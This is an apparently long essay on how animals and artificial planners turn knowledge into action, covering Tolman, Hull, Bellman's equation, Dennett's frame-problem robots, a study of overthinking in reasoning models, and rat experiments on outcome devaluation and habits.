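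The activation postulate also does not by itself explain a rat's choices in a long maze. The food is next to the last of fourteen junctions, so the meal must somehow give valence to the correct alley at the first junction, a long way from the food. If valence moved back only one junction on each run, the late-fed rats would have needed about two weeks to improve throughout the maze, but their errors dropped overnight.

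Tolman came to a similar rule in "Principles of Performance" (1955), a title that implies that principles of learning are not enough. Delmore counts it among the papers in which Tolman kept drawing his spatial diagrams. Its central idea is the performance vector, an arrow representing the animal's tendency to carry out an act. The arrow grows longer with the animal's need, the valence of the goal it expects, and the strength of its expectancy that the act will lead there, and shorter with the effort that the animal expects and would rather avoid. A rat may therefore know that pressing a heavy lever brings food, and want the food, but not press it.

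Neither version included a way to measure an expectancy independently of the behavior it was supposed to predict. An experimenter could count a rat's runs and the hours since it had eaten, and assume that expectancy rose with the number of runs and need rose with the hours. This was enough to predict whether a tendency would rise or fall, but not which of two nearly equal tendencies would be stronger.

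### Four ideas where one will not do

The product rule needs valence as well as expectancy. *A Logical Analysis of Tolman's Theory of Learning* (Lambert, 1956), a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Michigan State University, gives a reason to doubt that a better definition of expectancy would make the rest unnecessary, as a defender of Tolman might hope. Lambert rebuilt the theory of Tolman's 1932 book in modern symbolic logic, so that every statement is either a postulate or derivable from the postulates.

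A system of this kind has to start from some terms it does not define, which logicians call primitive. Lambert's primitive terms include demand, expectation, sensory reception (what the animal takes in through its senses) and response tendency. None of these is defined using the others, so a statement about what a rat expects does not by its meaning alone entail anything about what the rat tends to do. That inference requires a postulate that mentions both expectation and response tendency.

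This puts Guthrie's complaint into logical form and shows how to meet it. The gap would defeat Tolman's theory only if he could not add postulates about demand and response, and every theory of behavior adds some. MacCorquodale and Meehl had doubted whether the results on latent learning followed from Tolman's theory. Lambert claims that at least some of them can be deduced in his own system. He built the system in two stages and attached times to its statements in the second. A theory of latent learning can hardly do without these times, since it has to allow a rat to keep an expectation from Monday to Tuesday while its demand changes.

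Lambert wanted to use logic to see which statements follow from which, and how few a theorist has to assume. He did not think that formal symbols make a theory precise, since in his view only people are precise or imprecise. His use of logic is helpful for Guthrie's objection because the tacit assumption that hungry animals act on their expectations has to be stated as a postulate before anyone can derive a movement from it.

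### The answer from the stimulus-response school

Hull's theory also needed more than learning to produce a movement. In November 1949 he completed a list of eighteen postulates, the latest result of work that filled twenty-six volumes of handwritten notebooks. As Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, has it, the tendency to make a learned response, which he called reaction potential, is a product of five quantities:

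E = D × V × K × J × H

H is habit strength, which grows with the number of rewarded trials. D is drive, such as hunger. V depends on the intensity of the stimulus, K depends on the amount of food the animal gets, and J shrinks as the delay before the food grows. Hull gave figures for some of these. Hunger drive peaks about 59 hours after the last meal, and by about 100 hours starvation has reduced it so much that the animal no longer responds.

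Because the five quantities multiply, a habit without drive produces no behavior. A well-fed rat can have a strong habit of turning left and still stay where it is. Hull's habits therefore depend on drive to produce behavior, just as Tolman's expectancies depend on demand, and the leading stimulus-response theory also distinguishes what an animal has learned from what it does. Guthrie avoided this distinction only because he made hunger one of the stimuli to which the movement is attached.

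Hull also stated how a tendency becomes a movement. A response occurs only if its reaction potential exceeds a threshold. If the potentials of two incompatible responses both exceed it, the animal makes the one with the greater potential at that moment. The potentials fluctuate, so the same rat can turn left on one run and right on the next. MacCorquodale and Meehl used Hull's term "reaction potential" for the product in their own theory, and the rule that the animal acts on its strongest tendency works equally well in either theory.

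There was also evidence that rats anticipate food. Hull and Spence explained it without Tolman's expectancies, using what they called the fractional anticipatory goal response. A rat that eats at the end of a maze chews, swallows and salivates. Without food it cannot do all of this, but it can salivate a little and move its mouth slightly. These partial responses become attached to the stimuli present when the rat eats, and then to similar and earlier stimuli along the way. Soon the rat begins to salivate as it enters the correct alley. The salivation and mouth movements produce sensations, which serve as further stimuli to which running can become attached.

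Guthrie had suggested something similar in his article about a rat pulling a string for food. On his account, a nibble of food makes the rat salivate and chew, some of this response persists into the next trial, and the rat then pulls the string with a "set to eat". He granted that in this sense the string becomes what Tolman called a sign.

On this account, expecting food is already a small action, so there is no gap between expecting and acting. According to *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Spence took his doctorate under Robert Yerkes but owed more to Hull. He made the vigor of the anticipatory response the measure of incentive. He also added incentive to drive, where Hull had multiplied them, so in his version an attractive reward can move an animal that is hardly hungry.

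Salivating in anticipation of food can explain why a rat runs faster once it has found food, but it is less clear that it can explain which way the rat turns. A rat that salivates at the junction has the same taste in its mouth whether it goes left or right. To explain the choice, Hull and Spence need the response to be stronger when the rat faces the correct alley, so the rat must look at each alley in turn. This looking, called vicarious trial and error, therefore has a use in their theory as well, but their explanation covers only alleys that have come to resemble or precede the place where the rat ate. Tolman's expectancy contains more, since it includes where each turn leads, and for that reason it needs an additional rule to produce action.

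### From a conclusion to a movement

None of these rules covers someone who works out a new course of action and then has to carry it out. Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist who took no part in the debate over rats, treated carrying out the action as a separate step in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He thought that people and some animals have a small working model of the world in their heads and try out possibilities on it.

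Craik divided thinking into three steps. The thinker first translates something in the world into symbols, which may be words, numbers or states of the nervous system. The thinker then reasons from these symbols to others. Finally, the thinker translates the results back into events in the world, as an engineer does in building a bridge from a design. Craik allowed that this last step could be just noticing that a prediction has come true.

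That allowance matters for Guthrie's objection. Craik compared thought to machines such as Kelvin's tide predictor and anti-aircraft gun predictors. A tide predictor only produces a table of high and low water. A gun predictor calculates where an aircraft will be, and the crew or a motor uses the result to aim the gun. Both machines contain a model that runs ahead of events, but only the gun predictor is part of a system that acts on the result. By naming retranslation, Craik made clear that an accurate model does not include this connection to action, but he did not describe how the brain makes it.

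Miller, Galanter and Pribram tried to answer the objection. They used Image for everything an organism knows about itself and its world, and Plan for a procedure that controls the order in which the organism carries out a series of operations. They built Plans from a unit called TOTE (test-operate-test-exit), and their standard example was a person hammering a nail.

The person looks at the nail. If its head sticks up, he hammers, and then looks again. When the head is flush with the wood, he stops, and control passes to whatever comes next. Hammering consists of two smaller loops of the same kind. If the hammer is down, he lifts it until it is up. If it is up, he swings it until it strikes. In full, the sequence runs as follows:

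1. Test the nail. The head sticks up, so begin hammering.
2. Test the hammer. It is down, so lift it.
3. Test the hammer again. It is up, so strike.
4. Test the nail again. If the head still sticks up, return to step 2. If it is flush, stop.

A chain of trained movements would have to contain the right number of blows, but in the loop nobody has to know the number in advance, because the person keeps hammering until the nail is flush. The same Plan therefore works for hard wood and soft. Knowing that the nail still sticks up also has a definite effect on behavior, since it determines whether he strikes again or stops. This is the kind of mechanism that Guthrie's more sympathetic readers had wanted, and it is much more general than the sowbug, because any operation can contain further loops.

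### Where the plan comes from

A rat can have a Plan for a maze in the same sense. It tests whether it is at the food box, and if it isn't, it runs to the next junction, turns right, and tests again. A rat with this Plan would move, but the Plan already contains the instruction to turn right. A theory still has to explain how the rat gets that instruction from its map.

Miller and colleagues suggested that someone with a clear Image of the outcome he wants can use it to supply the conditions to test for, and that these tests, put in order, make a rough Plan. This works well for hammering a nail, where the desired state is visible and each blow brings it nearer. In a maze, an image of the food box supplies only the final test. It does not contain the turn at the first junction, and a rat that only reduced its distance from the food would run into the dead ends that point toward it. The map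 may contain the correct route, but the rat still has to find it there. Miller and colleagues also thought that people seldom make a Plan from nothing and mostly remember or adapt an old one. That is plausible for a practised carpenter, but a rat whose usual path is closed has no old Plan that fits, so the difficulty that faced Guthrie's own theory returns.

Miller, Galanter and Pribram did not think that a psychologist has to explain why an organism carries out any Plan at all. They argued that an organism is always carrying out some Plan as long as it is alive and behaving, so the question is which one. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a creature full of knowledge would naturally sit still, since sitting still is also behavior. But it makes the choice among Plans the whole problem, and the loop has no rule for that choice. A carpenter may know how to drive the nail, make lunch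 and answer the telephone, and each of these Plans has its own test for when to stop.

Miller and colleagues placed values in the Image, along with everything else the organism knows, but they gave no rule for weighing one Plan against another. Multiplying expectancy by valence gives such a rule for choosing between two turns at a junction. To apply it to the carpenter, one would have to know, before he began any Plan, what each whole Plan was likely to lead to and how much he wanted that outcome.

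## What does a planner add to a map?

The carpenter needs a way to compare whole courses of action before starting any of them. A planner is a procedure that makes these comparisons using a model of the world. Miller, Galanter and Pribram did not describe one, although Richard Bellman had published the mathematics for it in 1957, three years before their book. Tolman and Honzik had worked much earlier, and Dolan and Dayan (2013) point out in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that before Bellman it was hard to measure how complicated the rats' task was in latent-learning experiments.

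### The parts of a choice

Dolan and Dayan describe a problem of choice using four quantities. A state is a situation the animal can be in, such as standing at the second junction. An action is something it can do there, such as turning left. A transition links a state and an action to the state that follows, with a probability where the result is uncertain. The complete set of transitions is a transition model. Each state also has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is for the animal at that moment. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers.

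The transition model is the map. Its entries have the same form as MacCorquodale and Meehl's expectancies. The reward function plays the same role as valence and, like valence, changes with the animal's needs.

These four quantities only define the problem. To solve it, a planner needs a search, which follows possible sequences of actions through the model and works out the outcome of each. It also needs a choice rule, which selects a single action based on those outcomes. The animal then has to execute the action, which takes muscles and some control over them. Craik called this last step retranslation, and Miller and colleagues' loop of testing and operating is a reasonable account of it.

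### Bellman's equation

A rat makes most of its decisions at places where there is nothing to eat, so the search has to give those places a value too. Bellman's equation defines it:

V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s is the animal's present state, and V(s) is the value of being there, counting everything good or bad still to come if the animal chooses well. R(s) is the reward in s itself. The letter a stands for an action, s′ is a possible next state, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to s′. The symbol Σₛ′ means multiplying the value of each possible next state by its probability and adding the results, and maxₐ means doing this for every available action and keeping the highest total. The Greek letter γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes a reward count for less the further off it is.

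The product P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) is MacCorquodale and Meehl's expectancy times valence, but V now appears on both sides of the equation. The value of each place depends on the value of the next, until the run ends at the food, where the value is the reward.

Before the rat runs the maze again, a planner can carry the value of a meal back from the last of fourteen junctions to the first. A path that begins with a turn away from the food defeated Tolman's sowbug, but a planner handles it like any other, because the value of a place depends on where it leads, not on how near the food it looks.

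### One map, several choices

Suppose three paths leave the start of a maze. Path A reaches food in three steps, path B reaches the same food in five, and path C reaches water in two. The rat cannot turn back once it sets out. It is hungry but not thirsty, so food is worth 10 to it and water is worth nothing. The discount factor is 0.9.

The calculation starts at the food, where the value is 10. One step before the food, the value is 0.9 × 10, or 9. Two steps before, it is 8.1, and three steps before, it is 7.29, which is the value of taking path A. Path B is two steps longer, so its value is 5.90. If the choice rule is to take the path with the highest value, the rat runs down A.

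| Rat and maze | Path A | Path B | Path C | Best path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, all paths open | 7.29 | 5.90 | 0 | A |
| Hungry, path A blocked | 0 | 5.90 | 0 | B |
| Thirsty, all paths open | 0 | 0 | 8.10 | C |
| No reward function | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

Real rats do not make the same turn every time, and a theorist can allow for this with a softmax rule, which makes the probability of choosing a path proportional to e^(value/T). Here e is about 2.718, and T, the temperature, sets how random the choice is. With T = 1, e^(value/T) for the hungry rat is about 1,466 for A, 367 for B and 1 for C, so the rat chooses A about 80 percent of the time. At a temperature near zero it would nearly always take A, and at a very high one it would choose almost at random. A softmax rule produces the kind of proportion that Tolman wanted from his blank function f₂.

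Suppose the experimenter blocks path A, and the rat finds the block and returns to the start. One entry in its transition model changes, the value of A falls to zero, and the rat takes B without further training. Dolan and Dayan illustrate the same ability with a drawing of a maze invented by Tolman and Honzik, which has a short, a medium and a long path. A boulder may block only the short path or both the short and medium paths. An animal that has only learned how long each path takes will try the medium path next in either case, but one that plans can tell from its map whether the medium path is also blocked and, if it is, go straight to the long one.

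If the rat is thirsty instead of hungry, food is worth nothing and water is worth 10. Path C now has the highest value, 8.1, although the map has not changed. This makes the most sweeping version of Guthrie's charge precise. A rule that took only the map as its input would send the hungry rat and the thirsty rat down the same path, because their maps are identical, so it could not be right for both, however complete the map.

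Without a reward function, Bellman's equation has no solution. The closest we can get to having none is to set every reward to zero, but then every path scores zero and the rule of taking the best path can't choose between them. A softmax rule would still pick one of the three paths, each with a probability of one in three, so the rat would run. But a rat with no map would run the same way, so knowing the maze would make no difference to what the rat did.

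An experimenter can estimate the numbers in the example from the rat's choices with all the paths open, then use them unchanged to predict what the rat will do when A is closed. That prediction could easily turn out false, and it concerns a situation the rat has never been in. The objection that a theorist could choose the numbers to fit whatever the rat did is therefore only partly right. It is right in that doubling every reward and the temperature leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so we cannot infer from choices alone how much a rat wants its food. The equation also does not specify a mechanism. It defines the values that a good planner should arrive at, and many different procedures, in a brain or a computer, could arrive at them.

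### The missing premise

A missing reward function is easy to overlook. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1974) observed that social scientists end their explanations with a piece of practical reasoning, usually with most of its premises left out. In his example, voters elected a Democrat because they were working men and believed that the Republican was against labour. Readers supply the unstated premise that the voters wanted a candidate who was on their side, just as they supply the hungry rat's wish to eat.

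Ten years later, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett made the same complaint about the associationist tradition from which stimulus-response theory came. In his example, two children take cookies from a jar without asking. One of them is spanked each time, and she soon stops. According to the associationist, she has come to connect the idea of reaching for a cookie with the idea of a spanking, and that with the idea of pain, so of course she refrains. Dennett asks why the idea of pain should have this effect, rather than making her pirouette on one foot or recite poetry. Those effects would be absurd given what pain means, but a theorist still has to explain how anything inside the child comes to have effects that suit its meaning. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, agreed. In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), he proposed sharpening the lesson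 to say that understanding the mind properly requires thinking about actual mechanisms that could perform its operations.

### Popperian creatures

*The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) ranks creatures by how they find good behavior. Darwinian creatures have their behavior fixed at birth, and natural selection removes the bad designs. Skinnerian creatures, named after the behaviorist B. F. Skinner, try out actions and repeat those that bring reward. This works well unless an early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures, which seem to get by on imagination alone, try out actions inwardly first and discard the stupid ones. They are named after Karl Popper, who wrote that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

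John Holland, a pioneer of genetic algorithms whom Dennett quotes, saw two advantages in such an inner model. The creature can avoid a step that would lead to disaster later, and it can make moves that bring nothing now but set up a better one. Turning away from the food at the start of a maze is an example of the second.

A Popperian creature is no counterexample to Guthrie, because it does not act on knowledge alone. Dennett writes that its inner environment must favor some trial actions over others, and that most of those it favors must be ones that would also succeed in the real world. He warns against imagining a miniature copy of the world, in which a little hot stove in the head would burn a little finger. A theorist has to explain how the information in the head weeds out the bad actions. An inner model that only showed the finger on the stove would not do this, since something has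 to count the burn as a reason not to touch the stove. The Popperian creature therefore already has a reward function and a choice rule.

Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, counts a creature as Popperian only if something inside it assesses the consequences of actions. Dennett sometimes uses a looser standard, counting any creature that uses information to filter the new actions it tries. Godfrey-Smith objects that even classical conditioning would meet this standard, as when Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell predicts food. He thinks it uncertain whether any animals except people meet his own. He puts animals with cognitive maps in a separate category, which he calls Tolmanian. On his scheme, an animal could have a map and still be unable to try out an action in its head.

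Godfrey-Smith's best example is a lever that delivers food. An animal capable only of classical conditioning might learn that a lever press predicts food, just as it might learn that a bell does. If the lever happened to go down, the animal would expect to eat, but that knowledge would not lead it to press the lever. He concludes that "something must induce the animal to make the press". He does not mention Guthrie, but the animal he describes is a clear case of being buried in thought.

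Planning also requires the map to include what follows from the animal's own actions, not merely which events go together, because the probability P(s′ | s, a) depends on an action. Suppose an animal sees the wind shake a branch and fruit fall. It may learn to look for fruit after wind, but to plan, it must also work out that fruit will fall if it shakes the branch itself. Godfrey-Smith describes an experiment in which Alex Taylor and his team gave New Caledonian crows a puzzle box with a shortcut that depended on this kind of inference. The crows learned to repeat actions that had brought them food but did not pick up on the shortcut, while two-year-old children did. If this is how crows are, they can know a regularity well and still be unable to plan with it, because what they know does not include any action of their own.

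### Thinking without end

A very hungry planner with a good map can still sit motionless, because its search takes time. With three options at each step, there are 59,049 sequences of ten steps and about 3.5 billion of twenty. At a thousand sequences a second, it would take about a minute to search all the ten-step sequences and about forty days to search the twenty-step ones.

In a maze, Bellman's equation avoids most of this work because it needs only one value for each place, no matter how many routes pass through it. A maze with fifty places needs fifty values. But a person in a kitchen or a player at a chessboard faces too many possible states to compute even one value for each. Dolan and Dayan note that as a search goes deeper, it soon places unrealistic demands on processing and working memory.

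Dennett opens *Cognitive Wheels* with a story about three robots in this predicament. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 knows this, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

The designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of an action before acting. R1D1 also thinks of pulling out the wagon. It has just proved that this will not change the color of the walls, and has started a proof about the number of times the wheels will turn, when the bomb goes off. The next robot, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant, but it sits outside the room doing nothing. When the designers shout at it to act, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications it has found to be irrelevant,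 and then its bomb goes off as well.

R1D1 and R2D1 already have the goal of getting the battery, so a reward function would not help them. They also have a model that contains the right answer. Their difficulty is with the consequences of an action rather than the number of possible sequences, since R1D1 is considering only one action. A step in a maze leads only to a new place, but when a robot pulls a wagon out of a room, countless facts change or stay the same. The single symbol s′ in Bellman's equation stands for all of them.

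The story closely follows the history of artificial intelligence. Early programs deduced the effects of actions by formal logic, and they needed separate axioms for what did not change. One axiom might state that a blue block stays blue when somebody moves it, and another that it stays blue when somebody picks it up. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes called this the frame problem. Programmers tried to avoid it by assuming that nothing changes unless the description of the action mentions the change, but this assumption led R1 to overlook the bomb. Adding axioms about relevance did not help either. Marvin Minsky pointed out that a logical system with more axioms can only prove more theorems, so, like R2D1, it still produces the useless ones and adds statements that they are irrelevant.

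Philosophers then took over the name for a wider problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* quotes Jerry Fodor, who asked in 1983 how a robot's program determines which beliefs to re-examine once the robot has started to act. Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars reply that the robots fail only because their design is outdated, according to *Global workspace beats frame problem* (2010), a post on the blog Conscious Entities. They point out that the original problem arose in systems that could draw conclusions only by formal logic, and few people would now expect such a system to succeed.

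The reply resolves the problem of the axioms about blue blocks, but it is less effective against a case that Dennett had already considered. In that case, R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of every action, including the 0.997 probability that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot would still have to find that number among the others before the bomb exploded. Dennett remarks that a walking encyclopedia will walk over a cliff unless it can find the right knowledge at the right time.

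### Depth limits and stored values

The simplest way to end a search is to limit its depth. Suppose path A in the three-path maze is blocked and the rat looks only four steps ahead. Path B reaches the food in five steps, so the search stops one step short and gives B a value of zero. The rat is hungry and its map is correct, but no path looks better than any other.

A stored value solves this problem. If the rat has learned on earlier runs that the fourth place on path B is worth 9, it can search four steps and use that value instead of searching further. Discounting the 9 four times gives 5.90, the same answer as the full search. Dolan and Dayan explain how an animal can learn such values without a map. At each step, it compares its prediction with the reward it gets there plus its prediction at the next step, then corrects the earlier prediction by the difference.

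Stored values are quick to use because they replace calculation with memory, but they can be out of date. A 9 stored when the rat was hungry is still 9 after the rat has eaten its fill. A search that ends by looking up that 9 will still give path B a value of 5.90, and the rat may run to food it does not want. How brains divide the work between planning and stored values is a question for experiments on animals.

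A planner can also save time by pruning, or dropping some branches of the search without following them to the end. Pruning is risky in much the same way. Dolan and Dayan suggest that people may automatically drop any branch that begins with a punishment, even when it leads to a reward that outweighs the punishment.

### When to stop

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a more principled answer in 1991. They treated a computation as an action like any other. Its value is the expected improvement in the agent's final choice of action, minus what the agent loses by computing, mostly through delay. The agent should keep thinking while some further computation has a positive value, and otherwise act.

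All the paths seem open to the hungry rat, but it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that A is blocked, and running into the block would end the trial without food. It could settle the question by thinking harder about what it saw on its last run. If it acts at once, A is worth 0.9 × 7.29, or 6.56, which still beats 5.90 for B. If it thinks first, it will take A nine times out of ten and B the tenth time, for an average of 7.15. Thinking therefore adds 0.59, before subtracting anything for the time or effort it takes.

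But thinking delays the meal, and a delay of one step multiplies the average by 0.9, reducing it from 7.15 to 6.44. That is less than the 6.56 for running at once, so the rat should just run. If it could settle the question in half a step, the average would be 6.78 and thinking would be worthwhile. If the rat were certain that A was open, thinking could not change its choice, so even the shortest delay would be a waste. R1D1's proof about the color of the walls was a waste for the same reason, since no result could have given the robot a reason to leave the wagon behind.

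But the rat has to work out the value of thinking, which also takes time. It would then need to know whether that calculation was worth making, whether it was worth finding that out, and so on. If it had to answer all of these questions before acting, it would never act.

In practice, Russell and Wefald used approximations. A program can estimate the benefit of one more computation by assuming that it will act immediately afterwards, which is much easier than considering every possible course of further computation. It follows this estimate without first calculating whether the estimate is worth making. More generally, the regress ends wherever some part of the system stops the search without deliberating about whether to stop. That part could be a timer, a depth limit or a learned habit of giving up. Dennett makes a similar point about relevance when he requires that a robot's working knowledge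 be "well-chosen, but not chosen by exhaustive consideration".

Rules of this kind will sometimes stop the search too soon, and a robot that uses one may wheel out the bomb with the battery. No check can remove this risk completely, because checking whether the search stopped too soon would reopen it. This supports Guthrie in a small way, since even the most thoughtful planner must ultimately rely on something that responds to a signal by acting, which is how he thought rats behaved.

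### A measured case

Philosophers have imagined deliberation that goes on too long. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for it in reasoning models, which are language models that work through a long chain of reasoning before they answer or act. They asked 19 models, some of them ordinary language models, to repair real software faults from a collection called SWE-bench Verified. A model could read files, change them and run tests, or it could keep reasoning about what those actions would do.

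Cuadron and colleagues collected 4,018 records of such attempts. Another language model scored each record from 0 to 10 for how far the agent relied on its own reasoning instead of feedback from the computer. Four human experts separately scored 20 of the records, and their scores agreed well with the automatic ones. One high-scoring pattern was "analysis paralysis", in which the agent wrote increasingly elaborate plans but carried out very little of them. The reasoning models scored nearly three times as high as the others on average, and higher scores were associated with fewer repairs.

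This correlation does not prove that the long deliberation caused the failures, since a difficult fault could make a model both think longer and fail. The score also covers agents that were not stuck in thought, but gave up too early or took several actions without waiting for results.

The costs are easier to interpret. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, repaired 29.1 percent of the faults at high reasoning effort, for $1,400, and 21.0 percent at low effort, for $400. Cuadron and colleagues then ran the low setting twice on each fault and kept the attempt with the lower overthinking score, which raised the figure to 27.3 percent for $800. Compared with a single low-effort run, high effort added 8.1 percentage points for an extra $1,000, while a second low-effort run added 6.3 points for an extra $400. Three low-effort runs reached 30.3 percent, better than the high-effort run and still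 cheaper. More thought improved o1's work, but most of the money would have been better spent on further attempts. The experimenters fixed the level of effort before o1 had seen the fault.

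## How do animals turn what they know into what they do?

A rat may press a lever because it expects a food pellet and wants one, or just because pressing has brought food before. Watching the rat can't show which is true while the food remains appealing. Experimenters can find out through outcome devaluation, which means making the food unappealing after training and then letting the rat return to the lever. This tests the step from knowing how to get food and wanting it to going and getting it, a step Guthrie accused Tolman of leaving to common sense.

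### Spoiling the food

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. They then put one group off the food it had worked for, and a control group off the free food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson describe the method in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005). The rats ate the food and received an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill, and after several such pairings they ate much less of that food. The rats then went back to the lever, which no longer delivered anything.

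The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the control rats. Later tests confirmed that the control rats had an aversion about as strong, so neither illness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. The test also delivered no food. If pellets had still arrived, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now brought something nasty. Without them, it had to combine two things it had learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now disgusting.

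Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that Tolman's view predicts this result. If an animal has learned which outcome an action leads to, its behavior should change when the outcome loses its value or when the action no longer leads to it. Guthrie's principle predicts that a rat returned to the lever should press as before, because the illness taught it no new movement there. Hull and Spence's followers have a better reply. The lever might have come to evoke slight chewing movements, and after the illness it might evoke something closer to gagging, which interferes with pressing. The experiment does not rule this out, but a connection between lever and pressing alone cannot explain the result.

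Psychologists now call an action goal-directed if it depends on both what the action leads to and how much the animal currently wants that outcome. By this standard the rats were not buried in thought, but they didn't need a map to press a lever. Dolan and Dayan explain that researchers moved from mazes to levers partly because a rat in a maze may be relying on a special sense of geometry, or simply approaching things it associates with food. They also distinguish knowing what an action produces from knowing how places and objects are related. The clearest evidence that rats act on their knowledge therefore comes from a task that has little to do with cognitive maps.

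### Learning what to want

Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, found that a rat may keep working for a drink after it has drunk its fill. They gave half of their 32 rats one flavored drink and the other half another. For six days, each rat alternated between being thirsty and having as much water as it liked. Half the rats tasted their drink only on the thirsty days, and half only on the days with free water. All of them then learned, while thirsty, to press a lever for their drink. Before a test in which the lever delivered nothing, half of each of these two groups could drink water freely again.

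| State when the rat first tasted the drink | State in the test | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |

Only the rats that were no longer thirsty and had tasted the drink in that state before pressed reliably less than the others. Rats that had only had the drink while thirsty kept pressing for it when they had plenty of water. They even pressed more than the thirsty rats, but with eight rats in each group this difference could easily be chance. The rats had to find out what the drink was like when they weren't thirsty before their lack of thirst could affect their pressing.

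In another experiment, 36 rats pressed a lever for one drink and pulled a chain for another. Each rat had previously tasted one drink while thirsty and the other while not thirsty. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they worked less for the drink they had tasted while not thirsty, although they had earned both drinks in the same chamber. A general drop in energy would have reduced both actions equally.

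Psychologists call this process incentive learning. Tolman proposed something like it in 1949, and *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994) compares it to what he called the acquisition of "cathexes", or attachments to particular goals. Hull multiplied habit by drive, and MacCorquodale and Meehl multiplied expectancy by a valence that included the animal's present need. Under either formula, free access to water should have reduced the pressing at once. In these rats, need seems to have affected pressing through a value that they had learned earlier and could keep using after it was out of date. Tolman was right to separate what an animal knows from what it wants, but animals also have to learn the value of particular goals.

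Illness can affect behavior in the same indirect way. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, thirsty rats pressed for sucrose in one session and then became ill. In a later test, they pressed as usual unless they had tasted the sucrose again beforehand. On this account, a rat has to taste the sucrose and find it disgusting, because it does not infer from having been ill that sucrose is now bad.

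Robert Rescorla, by contrast, found that rats worked less for the food that had preceded their illness, even though they had not tasted it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the equipment explained the difference. In their chambers, rats pressed a lever and then pushed open a panel to reach the reward. Rescorla's chambers had no panel, so the lever press was the last step before the food. To test this explanation, Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats on a sequence of two actions. Half learned to press a lever and then pull a chain, and half learned the reverse order. After a single session with sucrose as the reward, eight rats received lithium chloride immediately and eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose.

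In the test the next day, the rats that had immediately fallen ill performed the last action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill immediately, and half of them then tasted sucrose again. Tasting it reduced the first action but had no further effect on the last. Sucrose could therefore have two values for one animal on one day, depending on how close an action was to the reward. Dickinson and Balleine attribute the immediate effect on the last action to signals that the animal associates with the reward, and the slower effect on the first action to its knowledge of what the action produces.

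Experiments with salt add a further complication. Dolan and Dayan describe rats that learned to press a lever for salty water when they were thirsty but not short of salt. When they later lacked salt, they pressed more than rats that had worked for plain water, even though the lever delivered nothing. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts incentive learning with an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. Their rats learned to avoid a lever that signalled a squirt of unpleasantly salty water. Once drugs had made them crave salt, they approached the lever immediately, before they had tasted the water in that state. The result means that an animal sometimes wants something before it has ever enjoyed it, but it does not refute the account of incentive learning, because the rats were approaching a signal rather than working for a reward.

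### When practice takes over

In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats learned to press one lever in response to one stimulus and another lever in response to another. Lithium chloride then gave half of them an aversion to the sucrose pellets they had been earning, and those rats ate far fewer. In a test without pellets, they still pressed the correct lever as much as the other rats did. When pressing brought pellets again, they pressed less than the others. The result without pellets is almost the opposite of being buried in thought, because the rats had learned that the food was bad and still pressed the lever that had earned it.

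Psychologists call an action a habit if the animal keeps doing it whether or not it still wants the outcome. After the outcome is devalued, moderately trained rats usually press the lever less, but extensively trained rats often do not. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this as a competition between planning and stored values, which record only how rewarding an action has been.

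Daw and colleagues proposed that whichever system has the less uncertain estimate of an action's value controls that action. Uncertainty here means imprecision in the estimate, not risk in the outcome, since a gambler may be quite sure of the odds on a risky bet. A planner learns faster from limited experience because one new fact about the task immediately changes its estimate at every step. Stored values adjust more slowly because the effect of a reward has to spread back one step at a time. But a search through many steps is prone to error, so Daw and colleagues assumed that each step adds some noise to the planner's estimate.

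In one simulation, a rat pressed a lever and then entered a food tray, and either a planner or stored values could guide each action. Both systems started out equally uncertain, but the planner was less uncertain early in training. After long training, the stored values were the more certain guide to pressing the lever, while the planner was still the better guide to entering the tray, which is one step closer to the food. When two actions led to two different foods, the simulated rat had less experience with each, and the planner kept control of the lever even after long training.

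Experiments on rats show a similar pattern, though the evidence about the food tray is weak. In one of the main experiments, the difference was significant only when Daw and colleagues pooled the healthy rats with two groups that had brain damage. The simulation also depends on assuming noise, because without it the planner would have stayed ahead on both actions by using experience more efficiently. Daw and colleagues were trying to reproduce a pattern, not the exact rates at which rats press.

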